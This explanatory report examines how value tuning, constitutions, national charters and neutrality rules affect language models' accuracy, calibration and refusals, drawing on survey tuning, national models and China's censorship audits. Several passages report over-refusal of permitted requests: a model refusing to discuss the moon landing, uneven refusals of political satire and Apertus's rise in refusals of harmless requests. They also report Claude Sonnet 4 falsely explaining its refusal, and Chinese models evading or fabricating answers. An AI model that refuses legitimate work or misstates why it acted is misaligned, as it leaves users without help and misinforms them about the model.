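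One study compared Google's Gemma3-12B, the Polish model Bielik-11B and the Chinese model Qwen3-4B with World Values Survey (WVS) answers from 63 demographic groups in three countries. No model was closest to the people of its own country. Qwen was furthest of all from the Chinese respondents, at a distance of 0.436. The researchers then used LoRA to tune each model on the five groups it had represented worst, with fewer than 1,200 training examples. Bielik's distance fell by 16.8%, and the match improved for all five groups. So survey tuning can bring a model closer to the real spread of opinion, at least for the groups in the training data.

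The improvement came with a tradeoff. Before tuning, the groups that Bielik represented worst were older Americans, and afterwards they were older Chinese people. Czolgowski and Iyasele looked for side effects only in how well the models represented other groups' opinions. Their research questions don't cover factual knowledge, so it is unclear whether tuning made Bielik less accurate in other ways.

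## Written principles, national charters and neutrality rules

A developer can write values down and have a language model apply them to thousands of answers, instead of teaching the values by example with survey answers. Anthropic introduced this method in 2022 as Constitutional AI, and the Swiss developers of Apertus used a version of it. In the best controlled comparison so far, two lists of principles produced models that had equal general knowledge but differed in which questions they would answer. Researchers have measured the accuracy and refusals of models trained on such lists, but apparently not their calibration.

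### How a principle becomes a training signal

In Constitutional AI, a model answers a request, criticizes its answer using a principle and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then writes pairs of answers to further requests, and a language model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle. These choices replace human judgements in preference tuning.

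The principles therefore have to be worded as choices. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) reworded "AI should be respectful" as "Choose the response that is most respectful". If training draws one principle at a time from the list, repeating an idea gives it more weight. The Anthropic constitution they used for comparison contained "harmless" six times.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this method is more transparent than RLHF, because the public can read and debate a list of principles but can't see why crowdworkers preferred one answer to another. However, the judge model is less transparent than the list, since nobody can tell from its parameters how it applies a word like "respectful".

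### Hedging in the right and the wrong places

One principle that Huang and colleagues collected from the American public favors the response "least likely to provide information without high confidence" in its validity. Suppose someone asks when a little-known bridge opened, and the model gives 1936 a probability of 60%. A judge applying this principle should prefer "Probably 1936, but I'm not certain" to "It opened in 1936". After training on many such choices, the model may learn to say when it is unsure.

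Other principles from the same public say that information should be balanced and reflect all sides. Suppose someone asks whether the moon landings were faked. One answer explains how we know they were real, and another reports that most people accept them while others have raised doubts. A judge that takes "all sides" literally will prefer the second, evasive answer, and the model will learn to hedge on a settled fact.

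The effect on calibration depends on which claims the model hedges. For example, suppose a model gets 78 of 80 claims right on well-documented matters and 12 of 20 right on matters where it has little information. Its accuracy is 90% in every row below.

| | Confidence, 80 well-documented claims | Confidence, 20 doubtful claims | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 97% | 97% | 0.07 | 0.50 |
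| Hedges only the doubtful claims | 97% | 60% | 0.004 | 0.83 |
| Hedges everything | 60% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The middle row results only if the judge rewards hedges on doubtful claims and penalizes them elsewhere. But the judge is given only the text of the answers, not the model's probabilities. It might still do this if its knowledge is similar to the model's, because the two will often be uncertain about the same claims. If it rewards cautious wording regardless of the claim, it would produce the bottom row.

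### Two constitutions for the same model

Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. After moderation, 275 statements remained. The researchers sorted the voters into two groups by their voting patterns, then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=P(\text{agree}\mid A,s)\times P(\text{agree}\mid B,s)$$

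A statement with 95% support in one group and 60% in the other scores 0.57, the product of the two shares. The cutoff was 0.723, and neither share can exceed 1, so every statement in the final constitution had at least 72.3% support in both groups. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule. The result does govern people who disagreed, but each statement needed much more support than a simple majority.

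They then trained one model on this Public constitution and another on Anthropic's, which they called the Standard constitution. Everything else was the same, including the human feedback data, the number of training steps and the random seeds.

| | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
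| Helpfulness rating (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |

None of these differences is larger than chance would produce. The comparison is better controlled than most studies of value tuning, and its result agrees with the earlier experiment that trained models on 11 mixes of American opinion. But both models had constitutional training, so the comparison can't show whether that training reduced accuracy. The two constitutions also shared about half their concepts, so a charter further from Anthropic's might have a larger effect.

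The models differed more in what they would answer. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained at length why the scientific consensus is that it was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. The principles about balance evidently didn't produce false balance here. Huang and colleagues suggest that the Public constitution's emphasis on objectivity favored the scientific consensus, and that the Standard constitution's warnings against condescending or accusatory answers may have made its model more deferential. They wrote their prompts to bring out differences between the models, so the examples illustrate a tendency but don't measure how common it is.

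The pattern reversed on political opinion questions. Across the political spectrum, the Public model's answers matched those of Americans 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the Standard model's did. The researchers believe this is because the Public model declined to give an opinion more often. So the same constitution seems to have made a model more likely to state facts and less likely to take sides. Most people who want neutral models would probably welcome both changes, but a test that pooled all refusals would not have detected them.

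When the researchers gave the Public model the principle about high confidence, it responded that accuracy should be a priority. This doesn't show that the model followed the principle, and nobody checked whether it stated things with high confidence only when it was likely to be right. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on how to write and evaluate constitutions, notes that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model follows any specific principle in its constitution.

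### The Swiss AI Charter

*Apertus* used the charter only for controversial topics and scored answers to all other requests with an existing general-purpose reward model. The charter should therefore have no direct effect on how the model answers a chemistry question. It is more likely to affect answers about settled facts on heated subjects. Whether vaccines cause autism is a factual question, but a filter for controversy could easily send it to the charter judge.

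That judge was Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It read the whole charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9. The developers averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. For example, a 70% probability of 8 and a 30% probability of 6 produced a score of 7.4. The training signal therefore reflected some of the judge's uncertainty. The judge then compared the five highest-scoring answers in pairs.

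The charter's second article calls for verified facts and sound reasoning, and Swiss residents ranked it the most important of the 11 articles. However, the judge's instructions for rating an answer include "Don't think or explain." A judge following them can recognize an answer that looks well founded, but it is unlikely to catch a plausible false claim.

The developers tested the judge by having Qwen3-32B make a good answer worse step by step, then checking whether the judge's scores reflected the order. The test shows that the judge detects drops in quality by Qwen3-32B's standard, but not that the judge applies Swiss values or penalizes factual errors.

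The survey behind the charter has a similar gap, because it had no comparison group abroad. The developers recruited 163 residents, and at least 92.6% of those who took a side agreed with each article. They conclude that the charter captures shared Swiss values. It may well do so, but few people anywhere would object to clear answers or verified facts.

The smaller Apertus 1.5 model's steep rise in refusals of harmless requests came mostly from DPO, so the later charter stage is probably not the main cause. But DPO also raised the model's charter score more than the charter stage did, so the DPO data may have carried some of the charter's values. If it did, the figures can't fully separate the effect of those values from the effect of DPO itself.

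### Where developers and governments put the line between values and facts

OpenAI's promise to leave facts unchanged when it localizes a model covers only its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. In these products, it also promises to mark in each response any content it omits for legal reasons, naming the type of information and the reason. Its limits on severe harms, manipulation and mass surveillance apply to every deployment, but OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 lists the commitments on transparency and safety-critical information separately, for its own consumer products. A ministry that builds a service on OpenAI's models therefore can't assume the promise about facts covers that service. OpenAI's statement on localization doesn't include test results.

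The version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude that Huang and colleagues used draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, content-safety practice and other organizations' principles. Anthropic also says it works to "train Claude to be politically even-handed". That aim concerns political values and does not specify what a model should do when the evidence favors one side's factual claim.

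A US executive order of July 2025 set two rules for language models that federal agencies buy, one on facts and one on values. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) turned these rules into instructions for the agencies. The truth-seeking rule requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The ideological neutrality rule requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Unlike China's content rules, neither rule lists forbidden subjects.

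The truth-seeking rule comes close to requiring calibrated stated confidence, but although it calls for doubt where evidence is weak, it does not expressly prohibit doubt where evidence is strong. Someone must also decide when reliable information is contradictory, and people often disagree about that.

Vought's instructions rely on vendors' documents, such as summaries of a model's training and benchmark scores. Agencies can also request bias test results, accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions, and details of any changes made to comply with another government's regulations, which could reveal value tuning for a foreign market. But the instructions set no test or pass mark of their own. The Department of Energy (2026) has since applied the two principles through its own contracts.

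In October 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, softened the AI wording for its contracts. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have models prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the GSA has dropped the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that makes outputs less truthful or more biased. The government may also run automated assessments of truthfulness, bias and "unsolicited ideological content". The policy took effect on October 19, and the law firm Wiley expects a formal rulemaking to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*).

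Critics doubt that anyone can test for ideological content without defining it. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation says the phrase could mean very different things to different people. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organizations had opposed an earlier draft, arguing that undefined standards of neutrality could make models less accurate and reliable because developers might adjust the models to suit whichever administration was in office. The groups were predicting how developers would respond to incentives, not reporting measurements, and GSA has since removed much of the language they opposed.

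No federal agency appears to have published results showing whether a model complies. In March 2026 GSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a partnership to select benchmarks and test models in real federal work, but the announcement includes no findings on neutrality.

### Ten models and political criticism

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested whether ten models from six companies treat governments alike (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech*, 2026). In March 2026 it asked the models about leaders and institutions in five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). It sent every request in English from an Australian internet address, so none of these places' laws applied to the person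 asking.

The models refused 34% of requests for a critical protest flyer or satirical limerick about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the freer ones. Each figure is based on roughly 2,000 requests but covers only five places. Taiwan, though free, had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above one of the restrictive countries. That suggests something besides speech law affects refusals, perhaps the dispute over Taiwan's status.

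The gap also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of requests about restrictive places and 16% about freer ones, Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%, and Grok 4 Fast refused none. The Board couldn't determine the causes. They might include the training text, preference tuning, deliberate restrictions or a mixture, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of value tuning.

It also doesn't measure factual accuracy. A model that won't write a limerick about the Thai king may still answer questions about Thai politics correctly. The other parts of the test didn't show the same gap in refusals. For both groups of places, models declined 41% of requests for an opinion and more than 90% of requests for content about violence. The Board also defined refusal broadly, including answers that gave both sides of a yes-or-no question without choosing one, which would count as hedging elsewhere.

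Some refusals contained a false statement. Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer criticizing Xi Jinping and stated that it couldn't make one about any other political leader either. But it wrote the flyer about Donald Trump all five times. The Board warns that models often present such explanations confidently even though they are unreliable. A user who believes the explanation ends up misinformed about the model, even if every fact the model gives about China is right.

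### Even-handedness and false balance

Even-handedness can improve calibration when it means applying the same standard of evidence to everyone. Suppose a model makes 100 claims that flatter one party and 100 that flatter its rival, all with 80% confidence. If 70 of the first party's claims are true and 90 of the rival's are, the model is overconfident about one party and underconfident about the other. But 160 of the 200 claims are true, which matches the model's 80% confidence, so the expected calibration error (ECE) for the whole set is zero. A tester would find the error only by scoring the parties separately. Vought's instructions mention a related check, in which vendors give a model matched pairs of prompts on political topics and compare the answers.

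*Collective Constitutional AI* also offers some evidence for even-handedness. The Public model, whose principles put more weight on impartiality, showed less social bias than the Standard model in all nine categories of the BBQ test. Many BBQ questions give too little information to answer. For example, a story might mention a young man and an old man and then ask which one was bad with computers, when the only correct answer is that it can't be determined. A model can lower its bias score by giving that answer instead of guessing from stereotypes, in which case its answers reflect the uncertainty better. But it can also lower its score by guessing wrongly in both directions equally often, and Huang and colleagues don't report which happened.

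The opposing worry is that a model trained to seem fair will treat a false claim as one side of a debate. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, which criticizes the first version of the spec, from 2024, calls this "bothsidesism" and compares it to the habits of institutions that don't want to look biased. It recommends making models acutely aware of the difference between facts and values.

There is little direct evidence of false balance. The needless hedging in OpenAI's InstructGPT doesn't count, because that model wasn't following a neutrality rule. The Standard model's refusal to discuss the moon landing is closer, because it withheld a settled fact on a touchy subject. But it is only one answer from one model, and refusing to answer isn't the same as presenting two sides. The Board's 41% is weak evidence of false balance, because whether a president has done a good job is largely a question of values,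 and a balanced reply may be the best one.

The wording of the rule probably matters. One principle in the Public constitution is to choose the response that is "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic". A judge could take that to mean favoring responses that state what the evidence supports, or responses that give every position equal space. The Public model seems to have learned to follow the evidence on the moon landing, but a different judge might favor equal space. A drafter can reduce that risk by asking for a plain answer where the evidence is strong and for several views where people disagree about values. The drafter can then test the judge on settled facts that one political side dislikes before using it for training.

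## National models built for local knowledge

A general model may answer questions about a country's laws, history and customs poorly because its training data included little text about them. Developers of national models usually add such text and tune the model's values in the same release. The strongest argument that national adaptation improves reliability is that the added text can make a model more accurate about the country. But that gain comes from the text, and published comparisons rarely isolate the effect of the value tuning.

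### What general models get wrong

In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 leading models on 1,064 questions about local history, beliefs, customs, language and culture. Native speakers wrote the questions in 11 languages from local sources, and each question has one short, checkable answer. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 67.9% correctly and 29.6% incorrectly. GPT-5.5 got 55.1% right, and 17 of the 21 models got fewer than half right.

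The models' stated confidence gave users little warning of wrong answers. For most models, accuracy was between 20% and 50% even when stated confidence was above 90%. Expected calibration error was 0.34 for GPT-5.2, which Chen and colleagues single out as reasonably calibrated, and 0.68 for Qwen3-Next.

These figures probably overstate the problem for everyday questions. When the researchers built the test, they ran three models on each question five times and flagged the questions that models usually got right. Reviewers could then revise or replace those questions. Favoring questions that models miss lowers accuracy and, if confidence stays high, raises ECE. Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded the answers, which is a reason for some caution about its own lead.

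Some of the low scores may come from models declining to answer rather than lacking the knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 gave no definite answer 17.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for its successor, Opus 4.7. The newer model gave fewer right answers (39.5%, down from 48.1%) but also fewer wrong ones (21.7%, down from 34.1%). The combined score on Thai questions fell from 51.0 for the older model to 16.9 for the newer one. Opus 4.7 is more likely to have started declining to answer in Thai than to have lost most of the older model's knowledge about Thailand, though Chen and colleagues treat the drop as uneven cultural coverage.

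Web search added four to five points for two models and nothing for a third, which was not enough to close the gap. A check found direct English-language evidence for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions, so a developer who wants a model to know these facts will mostly need local sources.

### What local text can add

The usual way to add local knowledge is continued pretraining, which means training a finished base model on more ordinary text. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) did this to Llama 2 7B with Basque text. Accuracy on a Basque trivia test, where guessing gets 26.6%, rose from 29.5% to 44.5% when the training mix also included English, but only to 34.1% with Basque text alone. The Basque-only result rose to 44.8% when the researchers kept a running average of the model's parameters, which smooths out abrupt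 changes. The Basque text therefore seems to have contained what the model needed, but training on it too abruptly lost much of the benefit. The experiment used no value tuning, so value tuning can't explain the gain.

Local text can also make up for a large difference in model size. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), an adapted model with 8 billion parameters beat an unadapted one with 70 billion on local knowledge and Basque proficiency, but not on any other test. The largest adapted model beat GPT-4o on knowledge of the Basque Country but was slightly behind the leading commercial models on most other benchmarks.

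The benefit is probably greatest for facts that people elsewhere rarely write about. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (2025) found that continued pretraining on Swedish text mainly taught models about people who are little known abroad, such as television presenters and actors. *Expanding Foundational Language Capabilities in Open-Source LLMs through a Korean Case Study* (2025) likewise attributes its model's strong results on Korean professional and academic exams largely to training on domestic papers, research reports and patents.

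But a small model built for local knowledge can still do much worse on local questions than a large general one. On the 84 French questions in Chen and colleagues' test, the French-oriented CroissantLLM got 11 right, and a general model of the same size (1.7 billion parameters) got 3. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large general model, had a combined score close to 80% on those questions.

A model may also have local knowledge that it uses better in one language than another. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested about 80 models and found that they were generally more proficient in English, which hid the advantage of asking about local facts in the local language. Nearly all the models showed this advantage once the study separated the two effects. This could explain why translating the questions into English raised scores in Chen and colleagues' test from 21.1 to 25.5. The models' greater proficiency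 in English may have outweighed their better access to local facts in the local language. Improving a model's command of a language can therefore raise its score on local knowledge without teaching it any new facts.

### Three national releases

Technical reports from Brazil, Qatar and Singapore, all from 2026, give the developers' own figures for the size of these gains in finished products.

Brazil has the strongest local result. The company Maritaca AI trained a general model on Portuguese text and Brazilian law, then tuned it on instructions and preferences. *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (Laitz, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored 97.4% on a multiple-choice test of federal legislation, compared with 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 86.3% for GPT-5.2, both at high reasoning settings. The questions require matching a passage to the law it comes from, or a law to its passage.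 The company wrote the test and had not yet published it.

Sabiá-4 was weaker at applying the law. On drafting tasks from the Brazilian bar exam, it scored 7.49 out of 10, behind Gemini (8.90) and GPT-5.2 (8.73). On 13 general and professional exams, it scored 86.6%, again behind Gemini (95.0%) and GPT-5.2 (92.9%). Laitz and colleagues do not name the starting model, so nobody outside the company can tell whether adaptation raised or lowered these scores. The only earlier model they compare it with is its predecessor, which scored 77.8% on legislation and 82.4% on the exams.

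Qatar's Fanar-27B allows a better comparison. In *Fanar 2.0*, Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma-3-27B base model on about 120 billion more tokens of selected Arabic and English text and code. Before any instruction or preference tuning, this raised the average on a set of Arabic benchmarks from 63.3% to 66.6% and left the English average almost unchanged (80.0% to 80.1%). The cultural tuning came later, so the 3.3-point Arabic gain came from the added text.

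Even this gain may not come entirely from new facts. In one of three training runs, the Arabic average fell to 57.3% after 30 billion tokens, then rose to 65.6% after another 8 billion, during which the developers gradually reduced the learning rate to zero. This short final phase probably helped the model use what it had already learned, since it is unlikely to have taught the model enough new facts to raise the average by eight points.

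Abbas and colleagues also compare the finished Fanar with Google's own tuned version of the same base model.

| Test | Google's Gemma-3-27B | Fanar-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU (exam subjects) | 72.2 | 74.7 | 73.7 |
| PalmX (Arab culture) | 70.7 | 72.7 | 74.7 |
| PalmX (Islamic culture) | 83.4 | 85.4 | 86.8 |
| MMLU in Arabic | 67.7 | 67.4 | 70.0 |
| MMLU in English | 77.4 | 78.9 | 82.4 |
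| MATH500 (mathematics) | 88.6 | 81.0 | 75.2 |
| Developers' test of Arabic cultural alignment | 3.34 | 4.32 | 3.27 |

Fanar was about two points better than Google's version on local knowledge, no better on general knowledge in Arabic and clearly worse at mathematics. The gains the developers highlight are larger because they compare Fanar with its nine-billion-parameter predecessor. On MMLU in Arabic, for example, they report a gain of 9.1 points, but Google's version scored slightly higher than Fanar.

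Singapore's results vary with the size of the model. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes two models that AI Singapore, a national programme, built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3. The programme trained them further on text in Southeast Asian languages and on reasoning, code and translation data, then tuned them on instructions and on feedback from a larger Nvidia model. The table compares Nvidia's tuned versions with the finished SEA-LION models. Scores are out of 100, where zero is no better than guessing.

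| Language | 30B: cultural tests | 30B: knowledge | 120B: cultural tests | 120B: knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.7 | 0 → 37.7 | 0 → 34.6 |
| Filipino | 52.2 → 65.4 | 61.2 → 68.3 | 53.1 → 71.7 | 49.9 → 79.2 |
| Indonesian | 56.1 → 58.3 | 71.4 → 76.1 | 48.8 → 67.9 | 75.7 → 82.6 |
| Malay | 31.9 → 45.4 | 61.6 → 53.3 | 41.5 → 54.9 | 76.1 → 80.1 |
| Tamil | 10.2 → 3.3 | not reported | 18.8 → 47.5 | not reported |
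| Thai | 50.7 → 49.0 | 57.7 → 53.8 | 50.2 → 62.0 | 61.8 → 62.8 |
| Vietnamese | 39.5 → 50.3 | 63.3 → 55.5 | 35.5 → 50.8 | 72.4 → 74.7 |

The larger model improved on every cultural and knowledge score. The knowledge tests mostly cover general knowledge in the local language. The smaller model improved on the cultural tests in Malay but lost eight points on knowledge. AI Singapore calls its knowledge scores in Malay and Thai "competitive" with Nvidia's models, which is generous because a newer Nvidia model of the same size scored 71.2 in Malay.

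Not all of the large gains come from local facts. The continued pretraining contained no dedicated Filipino text, yet the larger model's knowledge score in Filipino rose by 29 points. The later tuning did include Filipino examples, which may have helped draw out knowledge the model already had. In Burmese, the score for following instructions rose from 18.0 to 61.7, so part of the rise in the knowledge score may come from the model answering in the required form more often.

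AI Singapore does not give English scores before and after adaptation, although its earlier report, *SEA-LION* (2025), included tests of English, mathematics and reasoning.

Building a model in a country doesn't guarantee that it will answer local questions better than a foreign model. Chae and colleagues tested an earlier generation of models on questions from sources such as school, civil service and naturalization exams. GPT-4o scored about 16 points higher than South Korea's HyperCLOVA X on the Korean questions and about 27 points higher than Thailand's Typhoon on the Thai ones. Typhoon has only eight billion parameters, so the Thai result is better evidence of which product a Thai user should have chosen than of whether Thai training text helps.

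### Missing calibration figures

None of the three reports gives a calibration error or an abstention rate on factual questions. Training that adds knowledge could improve an overconfident model's calibration by bringing its accuracy closer to its confidence, unless it also makes the model more confident.

The Fanar developers found questions on which an unfinished version of their model made up answers, then trained the model to reply "I don't know" to them. They also trained it to draft an answer, answer a reworded version of the question, and compare the two answers before either responding or abstaining. On a broad set of hallucination tests, the finished model scored 59.5, compared with 58.3 for Google's version. The gain is small, and the score doesn't measure how often Fanar abstains or whether it abstains on the right questions.

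AI Singapore ran every test question eight times. It could use those runs to get a first estimate of calibration by checking whether answers that agree across runs are more likely to be right.

### Why tuning may not supply missing knowledge

In a paper subtitled "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data", Sahu and colleagues argue that tuning a base model can't make up for local facts missing from the data. They first point to a sharp drop in explicit cultural content between pretraining and the later stages. Much of this drop occurs because post-training data concentrates on subjects such as mathematics, which makes up about 42% of the instruction dataset they labeled.

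The share also falls within individual subjects. In the humanities and arts, 88% of the pretraining documents had cultural content, compared with 49% of the instruction prompts and 36% of the preference prompts. This comparison probably exaggerates the decline, because prompts are usually shorter than documents and have less room to mention a place or custom. The figures describe only the data, and Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much cultural knowledge models forget during post-training.

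They then tried two remedies. In one, they further trained a tuned multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters on only the cultural examples from a general instruction dataset. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points on social norms but fell by 0.8 on everyday cultural knowledge, 1.6 on general knowledge and 5.0 on school mathematics.

In the other, they trained a base model on the whole dataset, labelled by culture, region and subject. Compared with training on the same data without labels, this raised accuracy by 8.0 points on social norms and 2.3 points on general knowledge. Accuracy on cultural knowledge still fell by 1.0 point.

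Neither remedy improved cultural knowledge, which fits the argument. But the researchers had made the dataset by translating 50,000 English prompts into 66 languages, so it probably contained few local facts. The experiment shows that selecting or labeling cultural examples doesn't create knowledge, but it leaves open whether tuning can teach facts that the examples state. The gain on social norms also shows how a "cultural" score could rise without any improvement in knowledge.

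### Scoring knowledge and values separately

In *KorNAT*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) avoid this confusion by testing knowledge and values separately for South Korea. The knowledge test has about 6,000 questions from school textbooks and exam materials, each with one correct answer. The values test has about 4,000 questions on social issues, with answers from a survey of 6,174 Koreans. A model's score on each values question is the share of respondents who chose the same answer.

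The table shows two versions of the value score. The first merges degrees of agreement, leaving "agree", "neutral" and "disagree". The second counts "neutral" as the right answer whenever neither side has a majority.

| Model | Common knowledge | Values, three options | Values, neutral if no majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X | 70.7% | 0.318 | 0.414 |
| PaLM-2 | 66.4% | 0.532 | 0.302 |
| GPT-4 | 38.6% | 0.448 | 0.300 |
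| Llama-2 70B | 32.2% | 0.315 | 0.370 |
| Best possible | 100% | 0.626 | 0.625 |

A single "Korean alignment" score would have hidden the differences among HyperCLOVA X's results. The model, which its developers trained extensively on Korean text, had the highest score for knowledge of Korea but came close to last on the first value score. It led on the second because its answers often took no side. When the researchers asked it how someone from Korea would respond, its first value score rose from 0.318 to 0.505, so it could describe Korean opinion much better than its own answers suggested.

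Testing values and knowledge separately also keeps refusals from being mistaken for ignorance. GPT-4 declined about 14% of the value questions but only three of the 6,000 knowledge questions. However, the value score, like other scores that count matches, rewards a model for exaggerating the majority. GPT-4 also got only 47% of the questions on school English right, which suggests that the test's prompts or scoring understated what some models knew.

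The Fanar results also suggest that knowing about Arab culture is different from answering in line with its values. Llama-3.3-70B beat Fanar on both tests of cultural knowledge but scored far lower on the Fanar developers' test of cultural alignment. The developers also used that test to guide training, so Fanar was likely to lead on it.

Even an accurate answer can be misaligned by their definition. One example for Fanar's separate content filter is a reply giving a traditional recipe for Caribbean black cake, which is soaked in rum. The developers label the reply safe but culturally misaligned, presumably because of the alcohol. A model trained to avoid such replies could score higher on alignment while giving less information, even though added Arabic text had made it more knowledgeable in other ways.

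Most national releases combine training on local knowledge with value tuning, so a higher score on local facts is not evidence that value tuning improves accuracy. *Apertus* separates general facts from regional ones and includes a test of Swiss knowledge, but this doesn't isolate the effect of its charter. AI Singapore has released its models both after continued pretraining and after later tuning, so outsiders could test knowledge, values and calibration at each stage, though they would still lack a value-neutral control.

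## When the required values rule out certain facts

A model can favor a value and still report facts that embarrass people who share it. Suppose a government wants models to support national unity. A model tuned this way could argue against secession and still give the correct date and death toll of a separatist protest. But if the government also bans content that harms national unity, and officials would apply the ban to any full account of the protest, the model can comply only by declining to answer, leaving something out or stating something false.

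Preference tuning or survey training might make a model less accurate or less well calibrated as a side effect, which developers would be glad to avoid. But when a rule forbids a fact, the rule is meant to keep the model from stating it, so a developer who restored the accurate answer would be breaking the rule.

Many questions involve both a value and a fact. Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, asked five Chinese chatbots whether Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, has a mainland Chinese identity card. He doesn't. Four replied with a position on sovereignty, that Taiwan is part of China, and the fifth returned an error message. The four could have stated that position and also answered the question.

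### China's rules for generative AI

China has the best-documented rules of this kind. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023, and *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the main provisions.

Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. These categories are broad, so companies have to work out for themselves which true statements are prohibited. An accurate account of mass detentions in Xinjiang, for example, could easily count as harming the nation's image.

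Article 17 requires providers of services that could sway public opinion or mobilize people to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the service to the public. In 2024, 238 services completed this filing. Companies must also use lawful training data and screen and retrain their models to prevent illegal content. Under Article 21, violations carry penalties from existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data security.

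The regulator has since enforced these duties through audits and campaigns, including one against "abuse of AI technology" from April to July 2025. In June, it reported that the company BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. Removing a source from the training data may prevent a model from learning a fact, while a filter only keeps the model's answer from the user.

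### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) with five American ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 2). They tested most of them in 2023, and DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025. They based the 145 questions on events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Most take the form "Please tell me about the reporter Gao Yu". They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, in random order, though they couldn't complete all 100 for Ernie Bot.

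They counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key components of the correct one. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist who was arrested. The table shows the results for questions in Chinese. The last column is calculated from the other two and assumes that the inaccuracy rate is a share of all responses, including refusals.

| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Completely inaccurate, as a share of answers given |
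|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% | 21% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% | 34% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | 18% | 26% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| American models | 0–3% | 6–10% | 6–10% |

The difference in refusals is very large, but the difference in accuracy is less consistent, since BaiChuan and ChatGLM fall within the American range. In the regression from Pan and Xu's supplement, neither model's inaccuracy differs significantly from GPT-3.5's. But BaiChuan's low inaccuracy rate may be partly due to its refusals, because a model that declines most questions has fewer chances to get one wrong. If the assumption behind the last column is right, about a fifth of the answers it did give were completely inaccurate. The American range comes only from OpenAI's three models, because Pan and Xu left Llama 2 out of the accuracy test after it sometimes answered Chinese questions in English.

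The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after the researchers excluded refusals. But much of the gap comes from GPT-4o, whose answers were about twice as long as any other model's.

### Refutation, avoidance and fabrication

Pan and Xu found three patterns among the completely inaccurate answers. In one, refutation, the model disputes the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that there was "no official information in China indicating that he is a democracy activist". It added that everyone must obey the law and safeguard social stability.

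Avoidance is when the model leaves out the main point. When asked about internet censorship in China, one model answered that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law to create a clean online space. It didn't mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites.

Fabrication means the model makes something up. For example, one answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

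The examples of refutation and avoidance echo official language, but the fabricated example, which makes Liu a Japanese physicist, matches no official account. It looks more like the output of a model trained on little or no text about him. Pan and Xu acknowledge that complete inaccuracy can come from sparse training data as well as from filtering, so their 22% for DeepSeek doesn't measure only deliberate falsehood.

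### Why the comparison does not show causation

Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions to check whether the Chinese models were simply weaker or more cautious. The questions covered topics such as Deng Xiaoping, China's law against domestic violence and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The gap in refusals was much smaller there, and the Chinese models' answers were about as long as those of the American models other than GPT-4o. General weakness should have affected both sets of questions.

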